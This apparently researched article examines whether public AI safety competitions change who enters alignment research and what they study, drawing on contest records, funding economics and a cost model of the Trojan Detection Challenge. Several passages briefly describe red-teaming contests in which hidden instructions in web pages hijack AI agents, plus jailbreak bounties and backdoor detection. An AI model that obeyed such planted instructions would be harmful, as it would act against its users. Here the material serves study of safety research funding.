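# Do public safety competitions change who does alignment research and what they study?

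## The kinds of competition and what it would mean for them to change the field

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most people who do this work full time are employed by AI companies, nonprofits, universities or government institutes. A public safety competition is an open call that rewards outsiders for AI safety work, usually with money and sometimes with recognition or a route to a job. Organisers have run them since at least 2017, both to get particular problems solved and to find people the established organisations would otherwise miss.

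### Five kinds of competition

In a research prize, judges reward written proposals, papers or datasets on a stated problem. An early example was the AI Alignment Prize. In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000, funded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for novel ideas about alignment first published online before the end of the year. Anyone could enter, including teams and professional alignment researchers. The organisers judged entries subjectively, and Christiano had the final say. People who submitted early could get feedback and improve their entry before the deadline. The prize went through four rounds, according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a page on the forum that hosted the contest.

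A leaderboard challenge ranks entries by a score that a program computes. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opened on 28 May 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, runs it with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants write code that reads the weights of a neural network, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and estimates the average output of each neuron over random inputs. The code has a fixed budget of computation. For each test network the score is

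score = squared error × max(0.5, computation used ÷ budget),

where the squared error is the average over the neurons in the last layer, and lower is better. A final run on networks that no contestant has seen decides the ranking. The prizes came to $50,000 in the first phase and $100,000 in the second, as AIcrowd announced in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Residents of areas under comprehensive sanctions may compete and keep their rank, but cannot collect a prize. Besides the money there is a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Automatic scoring does not settle everything here. ARC also awards a prize at its own discretion, which under Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* goes to the method that most improves understanding of the problem.

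A red-teaming contest pays people to make an AI system break its own rules, so that its developer can fix the weakness. The security company Gray Swan opened one called Indirect Prompt Injection Black on 20 October 2026. Contestants hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read during a task, such as a web page or forum post, and win by hijacking the agent. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000. Gray Swan runs the contest on a public platform, the Arena, where it also offers training certificates and invites top performers to work on its testing for clients.

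A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay for each valid report of a flaw. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. Researchers submit reports through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and OpenAI's staff check each one against published criteria. For example, an attack that uses hidden text to hijack a user's agent must work at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its content rules, do not qualify, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI has a separate bounty for security flaws, and Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported a large rise in its rates. Besides money, a bounty hunter mostly gets a trial of the work. The effective altruism movement encourages people to choose careers by how much good they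 do, and its opportunities board lists OpenAI's security bounty, under the title *Bug Bounty Program*, as a way to test one's fit for a career path.

A hackathon is a short event, usually a weekend, in which teams produce a research report or prototype. Some organisers call it a sprint. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) will run online from 11 to 13 December 2026, with the security lab Abarian as co-organiser and four sponsors. It is free and open to anyone. Teams will work on telling autonomous AI agents apart from agents that a person is steering, and judges will divide $8,000 in cash among the best projects. Winners will also get introductions to mentors and a fast track into Apart's research fellowship, and the two organisers will invite the top teams to interviews or conversations about fellowships.

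The boundaries of these kinds are blurry. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* is a leaderboard challenge that offers entrants authorship of a paper and the top teams a workshop talk. Prizes for finished work fall just outside the definition. In September 2026, Harms (2026) awarded $48,000 for research already completed, without an open call (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). He hopes to make such awards regular and large enough for researchers to aim at them, which would make them work much like a research prize.

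### Timeline

- November 2017 to 2019: AI Alignment Prize
- Early 2022: Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize
- July to October 2022: CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge*
- July to November 2023: CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*
- October 2023 (deadline): ALTER prize for learning-theoretic alignment research
- March 2024 to April 2025: SafeBench, from the Center for AI Safety
- August 2024: Anthropic's expanded model safety bug bounty
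- September 2024: Gray Swan Arena
- August to September 2025 (applications): OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*
- March 2026: OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty
- May to October 2026: ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge
- June to July 2026: Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*
- September to November 2026: Predictive AI Evaluation Competition
- October to November 2026: Indirect Prompt Injection Black

### Entry, direction and duration

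Whether competitions change the field is three questions. One is about a competition's entry effect, the change it causes in who works on AI safety. Some organisers want this effect. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, open until May 2027, has the stated aim of bringing new voices into its subject. A contest might also have an entry effect by helping an employer notice somebody who had been trying to get into the field for years. In a comment on *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), a reader called Austin argues that prizes are good at this sort of talent-spotting, and recalls an essay competition whose sponsor, he thinks, hired the winner as an editor.

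The direction effect is a competition's effect on which problems people study. It can happen without any entry effect, if established researchers drop one topic for another. Whether that is good depends on what they drop. OscarD worries that a prize could draw people away from work that matters more. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), by contrast, wants people to switch, and says in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it hopes outsiders will improve methods its own researchers left incomplete.

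A competition can draw people to a topic more easily than to the intended approach. ARC hoped for methods that work out a network's behaviour from its weights. In the first phase, the best entries tended to rely on sampling (running the network on many inputs and averaging the results). The organisers then changed the network's shape to make other methods more competitive. Any measure of a competition's effect on research direction therefore has to cover methods as well as topics, because a tally of people working on "white-box estimation" would have counted entrants who relied on sampling as successes.

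How long the effects last also matters. A hackathon changes what its participants do for a weekend, and a three-month leaderboard challenge will produce three months of work on its problem, but neither changes the field much if everyone then goes back to what they were doing. The useful test is where participants are working, and what they are studying, a year or two after the prize money is gone.

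### What would have happened anyway

Suppose 100 people enter a contest, and two years later 10 of them work in AI safety. The organiser can truthfully report 10 placements, meaning jobs or fellowships that participants later took at safety organisations, even though 7 of the 10 had applied for safety jobs before they entered the contest.

The contest's effect is 10 minus the number of the same 100 people who would have ended up in safety without it, and nobody can observe that second number.

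Subtracting the 7 and crediting the contest with the other 3 is correct only if all 7 would have found jobs without the contest and none of the 3 would have. If a good result persuaded employers to hire two of the 7 they would otherwise have turned down, the effect is 5. If two of the 3 would have entered the field anyway, it is 1. The effect could even be negative if some of the remaining 90 would have found jobs by spending those weeks on applications instead of the contest.

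To do better, the organiser needs a comparison group of people who were just as keen and able but, for some unrelated reason, did not take part. Suppose 200 suitable people apply for 100 places and the organiser draws lots. If two years later 10 of the people who got a place and 8 of those who did not are working in safety, the best estimate is that the contest added 2 people. Even this is weak evidence, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points with groups of 100, and a gap of 2 could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser would need about 3,200 people in each group. One track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had 188 participants.

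A contest can also change who works on safety without changing how many people do, if a winner takes a post that another qualified applicant would have filled.

### Who enters, who wins and who turns up later

The 7 early applicants in the example are a case of self-selection. People who enter safety competitions are already more interested in safety than people who do not, and many are further along. Comments under the 2017 announcement of the AI Alignment Prize show this. One reader asked whether to submit at all, given that "working on this is my job". An entrant thanked the organisers for the push to write a post he had been putting off, and another had been turning an idea over for several months. The prize may well have led those two entrants to write when they did, which has some value, but it did not give either of them the idea.

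Organisers often add their own filter. Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build lie detectors for language models, rated applicants on their team and technical approach before letting them compete. Anthropic's earlier model safety bounty was invitation-only. If these entrants later do well in the field, part of the reason is that the organisers picked people who were likely to.

Survivorship bias also distorts the stories people tell about competitions. The top performer on the original Gray Swan Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. This shows that someone without a technical job can reach the top, but not how often it happens. The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, based on membership of its chat channel, and almost none of them have a story that a journalist would print. The same anecdote could come from a contest that changed the life of one participant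 in 15,000 or one in 50.

For these reasons, entrants, winners and later hires need separate counts. Suppose the invented contest had 5 winners, 4 of whom are among the 10 entrants now working in safety. Then 80% of winners work in the field but only 10% of entrants do, and an organiser who profiles only the hires will get 100%. The 80% is the easiest to misread, because judges choose winners for being good at safety research, and people who are good at it tend to have been doing it already. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced, for example, that the top award in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize went to two academics, one of whom also worked at DeepMind.

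Even the number of entrants is getting harder to trust, because a rise in submissions no longer suggests a rise in interested people. One person can send in several entries, and a team can send in dozens. AI may also do much of the work, and ARC encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like. In October 2026 Google froze part of its bounty programme for open-source software to stop a flood of AI-generated reports (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*).

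### Which evidence can separate cause from selection

Theory and cost models show what effect a competition would have if certain assumptions held. This helps in deciding what to look for, but it doesn't involve observing anyone. The list below ranks the kinds of evidence that do, roughly from most to least able to separate cause from selection.

1. Randomised experiments, in which a lottery decides who takes part or who can win what. Selection cannot explain the difference between the groups, beyond what chance produces. Researchers have run experiments of this sort on contests in other fields, and how far their results carry over to AI safety is a matter of judgement.

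2. Comparisons with people who narrowly missed out, or with topics that no prize covered. An organiser who rates applicants, as the Aletheia's Quest team did, could later compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. The method works to the extent that the two groups were alike to begin with.

3. Follow-up of participants whose starting point is on record. Apart's sign-up form has optional questions about people's current job, whether they are open to new roles and how much AI safety experience they have, from none to published work. With answers to those questions an organiser can at least set aside the people who were already in the field. There is still no comparison group, and participants who found jobs may be likelier to answer a follow-up survey.

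4. Participation records, lists of winners and contest rules. Records give a picture of who came, and rules establish what the organisers paid for. Whether anybody changed career or topic as a result is a further step that neither can support alone.

5. Success stories and testimonials. These can prove that something is possible, and occasionally a participant explains in convincing detail what he or she would have done otherwise. But organisers choose which stories to tell.

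## What theory and cost models predict

A funder who wants more AI safety research can pay people before they do the work or after it. Economists call payment in advance, such as a grant or salary, "push funding" and payment for results "pull funding". Most public safety competitions are pull funding, since contestants work at their own expense and the organiser pays only those who succeed.

### Paying for results

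OscarD argues that pull funding, such as prizes, suits problems where it is hard to predict who will find a solution but easy to check one. A grantmaker has to guess which applicant will make progress, and applicants often know things about their own chances that they cannot prove. With a prize, the funder can wait and pay whoever succeeds. If solutions are easy to check, judging is cheap and uncontroversial. A mathematical proof is far easier to check than to find, but in policy work it can be harder to tell whether an idea is good than to come up with it.

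A prize can sort researchers by their chance of success. Suppose two researchers would each have to spend $10,000 worth of time to attempt a problem. One has a 50% chance of solving it and the other 5%, and the researchers know these odds but the funder doesn't. If the funder offers each a $10,000 grant, both accept, and the funder spends $20,000 for a 52.5% chance of at least one solution. If the funder instead promises $20,000 for each solution, only the stronger researcher expects to break even and attempts the problem. The funder then pays $10,000 on average for a 50% chance of a solution.

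Sayed and Snyder (2026) work out the general case in a preliminary draft, *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*. The cheapest scheme almost always includes some pull funding (prizes) and often some push funding (grants). If the funder must choose one, grants are cheaper when success has to be nearly certain or when there are few candidates, because even an enormous prize will not tempt people who expect to fail. Prizes are cheaper when there are many candidates, which is what an open call tries to achieve.

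All this assumes that people know their odds of winning. Newcomers to alignment often don't, so a prize may put off some of the talented outsiders an organiser hopes to find. The theory also predicts that prizes will appeal to people who can attempt the problem with little time or money. These could be researchers already working on the topic or specialists from a neighbouring field, and only the specialists would be new to safety. OscarD concedes that a prize may reward work that would have been done anyway.

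He also lists several drawbacks. If the winning conditions are bad, entrants will meet them without solving the problem. Expert judges can prevent some of this, but judging takes their time, and entrants may learn to look good to the panel. Judges can also undermine a contest that had clear rules. *pulling on ai safety with money*, a 2026 essay in favour of very large safety prizes, describes a contest run by XPRIZE, an organisation known for big technology prizes. Several teams met the objective criteria but failed a subjective judgement, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize.

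Prizes risk drawing people away from more important topics. Even a well-specified prize also gives teams a reason to withhold their results, so they repeat one another's work. OscarD suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found.

People without savings cannot easily spend months working for a prize they might not win, and cautious people may not want to. The financial risk is probably greatest for outsiders, because salaried researchers can sometimes enter on their employer's time. OscarD suggests combining prizes with grants. *pulling on ai safety with money* proposes that investors fund promising contestants in return for equity, which might work for a prize worth billions but is unlikely to work for one worth $50,000.

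Paying later may benefit the funder. OscarD thinks a philanthropist whose investments are growing fast could more than double the money by waiting. A reader replied that this holds only if the funder expects better returns than the contestants do. A contestant who could double £1 million in a year has no reason to prefer £2 million next year.

### Which safety problems suit a prize

In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) suggest that funders ask whether they can describe the work, specify a successful solution, and identify the most capable people to do it. A prize is a good option for a funder who can specify success but doesn't know whom to hire. "Improve pandemic preparedness" is precise enough for a grant, but a prize needs a goal such as a vaccine with a stated effectiveness against stated viruses. Otherwise researchers may reasonably fear that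 the funder will declare their work inadequate and keep the money.

OscarD doubts that anyone can write such a specification for alignment, or even for a narrow part of it. He is most hopeful about compute verification, tools for checking what computer chips are used for. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, falls somewhere between the two. A contest could ask entrants to build a monitor that catches a set share of a stronger model's malicious actions on a fixed computing budget. Some problems in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also have checkable answers. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger in a model. But OscarD warns that interpretability changes quickly, and a prize for one approach could be out of date within a year.

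If funders follow this advice, prizes will cluster on problems with checkable answers, some of which matter less than the problems left out. A reader of *pulling on ai safety with money* argued that many technical alignment problems have no robust measure of success, and that where one exists, an AI system may already be able to work on the problem by trial and error. New human researchers might then be least useful on the problems that best suit a contest.

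Even a correct solution may go unused. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, note that prizes have typically rewarded demonstration projects rather than innovations ready for wide use. They propose tying part of the reward to whether anyone buys the result.

### When only part of the work earns a reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a reward for one kind of work can damage another. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics prefer a flat salary because they expect teachers to stop teaching what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

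In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks for a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. The worker shifts effort toward the task with the higher return until an extra hour on either brings the same return. An employer can't pay a bonus for a task it can't measure, so if the worker doesn't care how hours are split between the two tasks, any bonus on the measured one draws all the effort to it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the other task is easy to measure. This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus because they like it, which seems true of many researchers.

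When the tasks are less interchangeable, some bonus can be worthwhile. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If d is negative, so that measured work makes the other work easier, the bonus should be larger than B₁.

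Imagine a researcher with 40 hours a month for safety. She can look for prompts that break a model, which a contest scores, or work out why those prompts succeed, which it does not. She likes both equally but tires of each, so her satisfaction from a task is 10 times the square root of the hours she gives it. The contest adds an expected reward of R times the square root of her scored hours. She does best when

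√(scored hours) ÷ √(unscored hours) = (10 + R) ÷ 10.

Suppose also that her month's value to the field is √(scored hours × unscored hours), so neither task has any value without the other.

| Strength of reward (R) | Scored hours | Unscored hours | Value to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| 20 | 36 | 4 | 12 |

If the number of successful prompts also grows with the square root of the hours, she finds about 26% more of them under the moderate reward and 34% more under the larger one. This looks like a success to the organiser, even though the value of her research falls by 20% or 40%.

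New entrants could change this conclusion. Under the moderate reward, a person who would otherwise have done no safety research adds 16 units and each existing researcher who enters subtracts 4, so one newcomer offsets four existing researchers. Under the larger reward, two newcomers offset three existing researchers. The exact ratios come from invented numbers, but in general, drawing people to scored work does less harm when they had no other safety work to give up.

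Real contests may also distort effort much less than this. A prize fund of $50,000 shared among 200 people averages $250 each, which is small beside a salary, though prestige and the hope of a job add to the incentive. Attack work can also help with explanation by supplying examples to explain, in which case d might be negative. The theory gives good reason to look for a shift toward scored work, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the shift's size.

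Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, with strong bonuses only for the measurable ones. In AI safety, that would mean running contests on checkable problems and paying other researchers salaries or grants for the rest. Organisers of an open contest cannot enforce this division because anyone may enter. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) also stresses the non-financial tools that firms use alongside bonuses. Contest organisers have some of these too, such as feedback and authorship. ARC also uses money to reward work that its leaderboard does not measure, through a discretionary award for improving understanding.

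### A cost model of the Trojan Detection Challenge

The most detailed source for estimating the size of the effect is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). The Center is a nonprofit that does safety research and tries to expand the field. The paper's model covers the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a leaderboard competition about hidden behaviour planted in neural networks, along with a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS.

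The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability and peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. That topic is about making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each participant,

QARYs = S × A × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt,

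with the integral running over 60 years. S is the weight for the person's type of job, and A is ability. The functions inside the integral are research time (h), relevance of the topic (r), productivity compared with its peak (p), the discount for later work (d) and the probability of still working in AI (q). The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

The Center starts with a hypothetical programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Each goes from doing no relevant research to spending 1% of a 60-year career on adversarial robustness. That adds 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in total, a rate of 600 per $1 million. The Center then makes its estimate for the real contest in four steps.

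1. Cost and entrants. The budget is $65,000, of which $50,000 is prize money. More entrants mean a smaller expected prize for each, which discourages entry, so the model looks for the number at which the two balance. With the toy case's 0.6 QARYs per person, the contest produces 120 QARYs, which implies about 200 people.
2. Type of job. A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Students rise to about 0.67 on average after they graduate. Many contestants were engineers, so the total falls to 45 QARYs, as if the 200 people were 75 scientists.
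3. Relevance. The Center rates trojan research as 10 times more relevant than adversarial robustness and assumes that contestants do slightly more of it afterwards. The total rises to 360.
4. Time. Productivity varies over a career, some people leave AI, and each year's delay makes research 20% less valuable. The total falls to 26.

Ability doesn't affect the comparison, because the model sets it to average for everyone in these three programmes. The table shows the running total of QARYs after each step.

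| | Trojan Detection Challenge | Workshop | Social event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $65,000 | $110,000 | $5,200 |
| Cost and entrants | 120 | 340 | 180 |
| Type of job | 45 | 710 | 400 |
| Relevance | 360 | 5,200 | 2,100 |
| Time | 26 | 360 | 150 |
| Final QARYs per $1 million | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 |

Much of the contest's poor result comes from the weights given to different jobs. The workshop's cost-effectiveness is 3,100 to the contest's 1,800 when everyone counts equally, but 6,500 to 690 when a professor counts as much as 100 engineers. The social event also benefits from costing only about $15 per person, and the Center counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as attending. The Center does not conclude that funders should replace contests with social events, because social events are hard to scale up.

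### The 2% assumption

The step for relevance depends on what contestants do after the contest. The Center assumes that scientists, professors and PhD students were already 50% likely to be working on relevant trojan research. The other half of their research has a relevance of 0.1. Average relevance before the contest is therefore

0.50 × 10 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 5.05.

The Center then says that 2% of these people's research shifts to trojans, which brings the average to 5.15. That figure is right if the 2% applies only to the half that was on other topics, so that one percentage point of the total moves:

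0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1 ≈ 5.15.

Had 2% of all their research moved, the average would be about 5.25. Engineers do not shift at all.

A simple calculation comes close to the full model's estimate of 26 QARYs. At a 20% yearly discount, 60 years of steady work is equivalent to about 4.5 years today. Multiplying 75 scientists by 4.5 years and by a 0.1 gain in relevance gives 34 QARYs. The full model's estimate should be lower because some of the 75 are engineers, who don't shift to more relevant work, and because people retire or leave.

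In this shortcut, one percentage point of the work of 75 scientists equals three-quarters of one scientist's work. The contest's estimated benefit is thus about what the field would gain if one average scientist moved to trojan research permanently. A follow-up of 200 contestants could not reliably detect so small a change. If each researcher counted as either on or off the topic, an organiser would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 51% in the share on the topic, by the same standard as in the earlier lottery example.

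The benefit also varies widely from person to person. By the same arithmetic, one professor who switched permanently from a low-relevance topic to trojans would be worth about 450 QARYs, or 17 times the estimate for the whole contest. An engineer who did the same would be worth about 4.5, so six such engineers would roughly double the estimate. The model assumes no engineers do this, even though they seem to be the group most likely to enter safety research through a contest. It mostly models the direction effect and leaves the entry effect close to zero.

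Small changes to the assumed 2% shift also affect whether the contest was a good buy. The Center compares it with paying $500,000 for one year of a scientist with 10 times average ability, who would otherwise do irrelevant work. That produces 84 QARYs, or about 170 per $1 million, less than half the contest's 390. But if the true shift were below about 0.9%, the scientist would be the better buy. The comparison also favours the contest because contestants keep their new interests for years, while the scientist's benefit ends when the funding does.

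The choice of topic matters even more. The Center imagines a prize for research on "power aversion", which would aim to make AI systems avoid seeking power. It rates this topic 10 times as relevant as trojans and cuts the prize money by $15,000. It estimates a gain of 490 QARYs for $50,000, or 9,900 per $1 million. The Center attributes a tenfold gain to the topic, but 490 is nearly 19 times the 26 QARYs for trojans. This is probably because hardly anyone was already working on power aversion. If 2% of all research moves to a topic rated 100, relevance rises by about 2, which is 20 times the gain from trojans. If so, a prize does the most good on a neglected topic, provided that people move to it as readily as to a popular one, which the model assumes.

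### Guesses and later checks

These inputs are the Center for AI Safety's own "first-pass guesses", and nobody measured the 2%. The Center says that most of them came second-hand after brief thought, and that staff then adjusted them to be consistent. To estimate relevance, staff asked people who had run such programmes what they believed participants worked on before and after. The Center says this is not a robust method for such an important number, and its introduction to the models says it does not necessarily endorse the figures fully. It also says that the final impact estimate could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance.

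The number of entrants is easier to check. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions. About 200 people in 70 teams would be roughly three per team, which is believable. This is hardly an independent test of the model, though, because the Center built the model after the contest and used what it knew of recent events.

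Outside readers have checked some of the code. One commenter on the Center for AI Safety post calculated that the social event was supposed to raise attendees' research relevance by about 25%, which they found surprisingly high for a party. The commenter also noticed that the code divided by 400 attendees, although the model's average seemed to be about 312. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, asked where a stated tenfold advantage in ability came from, since the code appeared to give an average of one.

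Such checks can find errors in the calculation but cannot show whether contestants changed topic. The Center recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with a control group's. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the Trojan Detection Challenge. Until someone does, the 390 is best read as a hypothetical figure.

### A much larger prize for outsiders

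In autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed what would happen if a funder offered tens of millions of dollars or more, perhaps $1 billion, for solutions to hard alignment problems. The author spent about 16 hours on the analysis and warns that it likely contains mistakes.

Rethink Priorities based its estimate on the Millennium Prizes, which offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems. It took an estimate that people had spent 1 million hours on one of the problems, multiplied it by seven, and guessed that a well-run alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. This would add about 5% to its estimate of 3.1 million hours ever spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 per hour of work, and a $100 million prize would cost about $570 per hour if it attracted the same amount of work. Rethink Priorities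 gave a 5% chance to a much better outcome, with 1.75 million hours of work at a cost between $57 and $570 an hour.

For comparison, the Center's figures for the Trojan Detection Challenge come to about $12 for each hour of trojan research by an average scientist. Much of the gap comes from what each model counts. The Center counts a small contest's slight effect on what people do for the rest of their careers, while Rethink Priorities divides a huge prize by the hours of work it might attract.

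The Millennium Prizes are a doubtful guide. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades before anyone offered the money, so they would have spent many of the 7 million hours without it. The author also came to doubt the comparison after a colleague in the field pointed out how much prestige the prizes have among mathematicians. The author suggests that large salaries might be a better use of the money because they pay for nearly full-time work, while a prize may attract only ten hours of optional attention.

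The analysis leaves open who from outside the field would enter such a contest. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the author, argued that most entrants would have to be new to alignment for the prize to have much impact, since otherwise it would only redirect existing work. She doubted that money would attract the best of them, because people with established computing careers already earn well and would give up a lot by switching. Austin, the reader who praised prizes for spotting talent, makes a similar point in a reply to OscarD. He thinks organisers underrate seeking out entrants and giving them quick feedback, and overrate a large prize pot.

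Rethink Priorities reports that participation in earlier prizes run by the Center for AI Safety depended heavily on whether the topic was already part of mainstream research. It suggests waiting until a well-cited paper has defined a problem before offering a large prize for it. Waiting would probably bring more entrants, but more of them would already be working on the problem.

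## Research prizes: who entered, who won and what they did next

Cost models rely on guesses about how people respond to a prize. Records of real prizes are more reliable, at least on who won, and some entrants explained publicly what the prize changed for them. Most of this material comes from the AI Alignment Prize, the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize and the AI Alignment Awards.

### The AI Alignment Prize

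*Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the first round drew more than 40 entries in two months. The organisers therefore called the prize a success and tripled the money from the promised $5,000 to $15,000. They promised at least $10,000 for each later round.

| Round | Open | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
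| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The summary page on LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, but the four sums listed there add up to $60,000, as do the amounts in the organisers' original posts.

Entries fell by three-quarters, even though the fourth round stayed open more than twice as long as any other. Part of the drop may come from how entries were counted. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) give the third-round figure as a number of participants, and in the fourth round they asked each person for a single entry. Before that, some people had submitted a list of posts on different topics.

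Fourteen people shared the 17 awards. Three of them (Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner) won or shared eight awards worth $38,000. That total includes the share of one prize that went to Garrabrant's co-author, Abram Demski. In the first round, four of the six winners belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the Foundational Research Institute, both research nonprofits, and the other two had no affiliation. The second round had one unaffiliated winner, Alex Zhu, who took the fifth prize, according to *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next round* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). According to MIRI's newsletter, one of its research fellows and two of its associates also won prizes in that round. The three people listed as unaffiliated received $5,000 between them, a twelfth of all the prize money.

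Outsiders may have won at the same rate as everyone else but entered less often, so this doesn't prove that they did badly. A reader who asked for a list of all the first-round entries was told that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention to the winners alone. That is a fair reason, but without the list nobody can calculate the outsiders' success rate.

### Why entries fell

The average payout per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell. If people entered mainly for the money, the higher payout should have brought some of them back. One reader made roughly this argument in a comment on the final announcement, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners*. The reader reasoned that each entrant has a better chance with fewer rivals, so the number of entries should settle above zero.

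Slepnev disagreed. He thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige was the stronger incentive. A shrinking contest loses prestige, which puts off more people and shrinks it further. He also thought novelty had drawn extra entrants to the first two rounds. Ten times the money might have reversed the decline, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries. Entrants also couldn't have known how good their odds were, because the organisers decided the final sums after seeing the work.

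Some winners' comments support his view about prestige. Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second round, wrote that recognition mattered more than the money, and attributed the same thought to John Maxwell, a winner in the previous round.

One entrant offered another explanation, estimating that around 30 people had entered early on and then given up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could realistically produce. The entrant had felt the same way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motivation. Another reader said that submitting anything had come to seem pointless, since the winners were mostly fairly established people who would have done the work anyway. That reader had forgotten about the prize until the post announcing its end.

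Yet one reader reported, under the first announcement, putting real effort into alignment because of the prize, and was confident that money wasn't the reason. The winners' names had made an impression on this person that the original rules had not, possibly because they included somebody the reader had once argued with on the forum and thought of as an equal. The reader guessed that the prize showed that serious researchers wanted input from "random amateur LW readers like me". If both accounts are typical, the early winners strongly influence who enters later, because amateurs may be encouraged by seeing a peer on the list and put off by seeing a long paper by two academics.

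The end of the prize disappointed several people who had planned to enter later. One had missed the last deadline and was hoping for a fifth round, and another had expected to have more worth submitting later in their PhD. Another reader thought a year was too short for a fair trial, because good alignment research might take six months to develop and people will plan such work around a prize only if they believe it will still exist when they finish. That seems right to me for any prize meant to change careers, but keeping a prize running is expensive, because the funder has to keep paying established researchers while it waits for new ones.

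Slepnev's own reason for stopping was that he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing and had no good ideas for making it grow. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons, and readers were still asking for them months later.

### Would the winners have done the work anyway?

A 67-page paper by Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize in the second round. One reader objected that the paper must have been under way before the round opened, and saw no point in rewarding it if the aim was to cause new work. Someone writing as the prize's funder, presumably Christiano, replied that he wanted a world in which good alignment work reliably earns money. Paying only for work the prize had caused would save him money, he wrote, but every winner would then have to make it look as if the prize had made the difference. Mowshowitz and Slepnev did not change the rules.

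A few winners thought the prize had affected whether or when they wrote their entries, although the organisers did not select for this. Garrabrant's first-round winner classified the ways that pursuing a proxy for a goal can go wrong. He said he probably would not have finished it without the prize, as about a fifth of it had been in his drafts for months. He thought that finishing it had also started him writing in public and led to his later posts. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, and she thought that without the prize she would probably have written her third-round essay on her research agenda much later or not at all.

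Both were talking to the people who had just paid them, so their accounts call for some caution, though the half-written draft is a convincing detail. Both were already at MIRI, so they describe a change in what existing researchers wrote and when, rather than new people entering the field.

Turner said he developed his winning third-round entry, a way of limiting an AI's side effects, in his spare time, at perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week, while researching the design of molecules and finishing his coursework. He was responding to a reader who worked on LessWrong and had claimed that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment for a living or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. Even after winning again in the fourth round, Turner had no research funding during term and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant.

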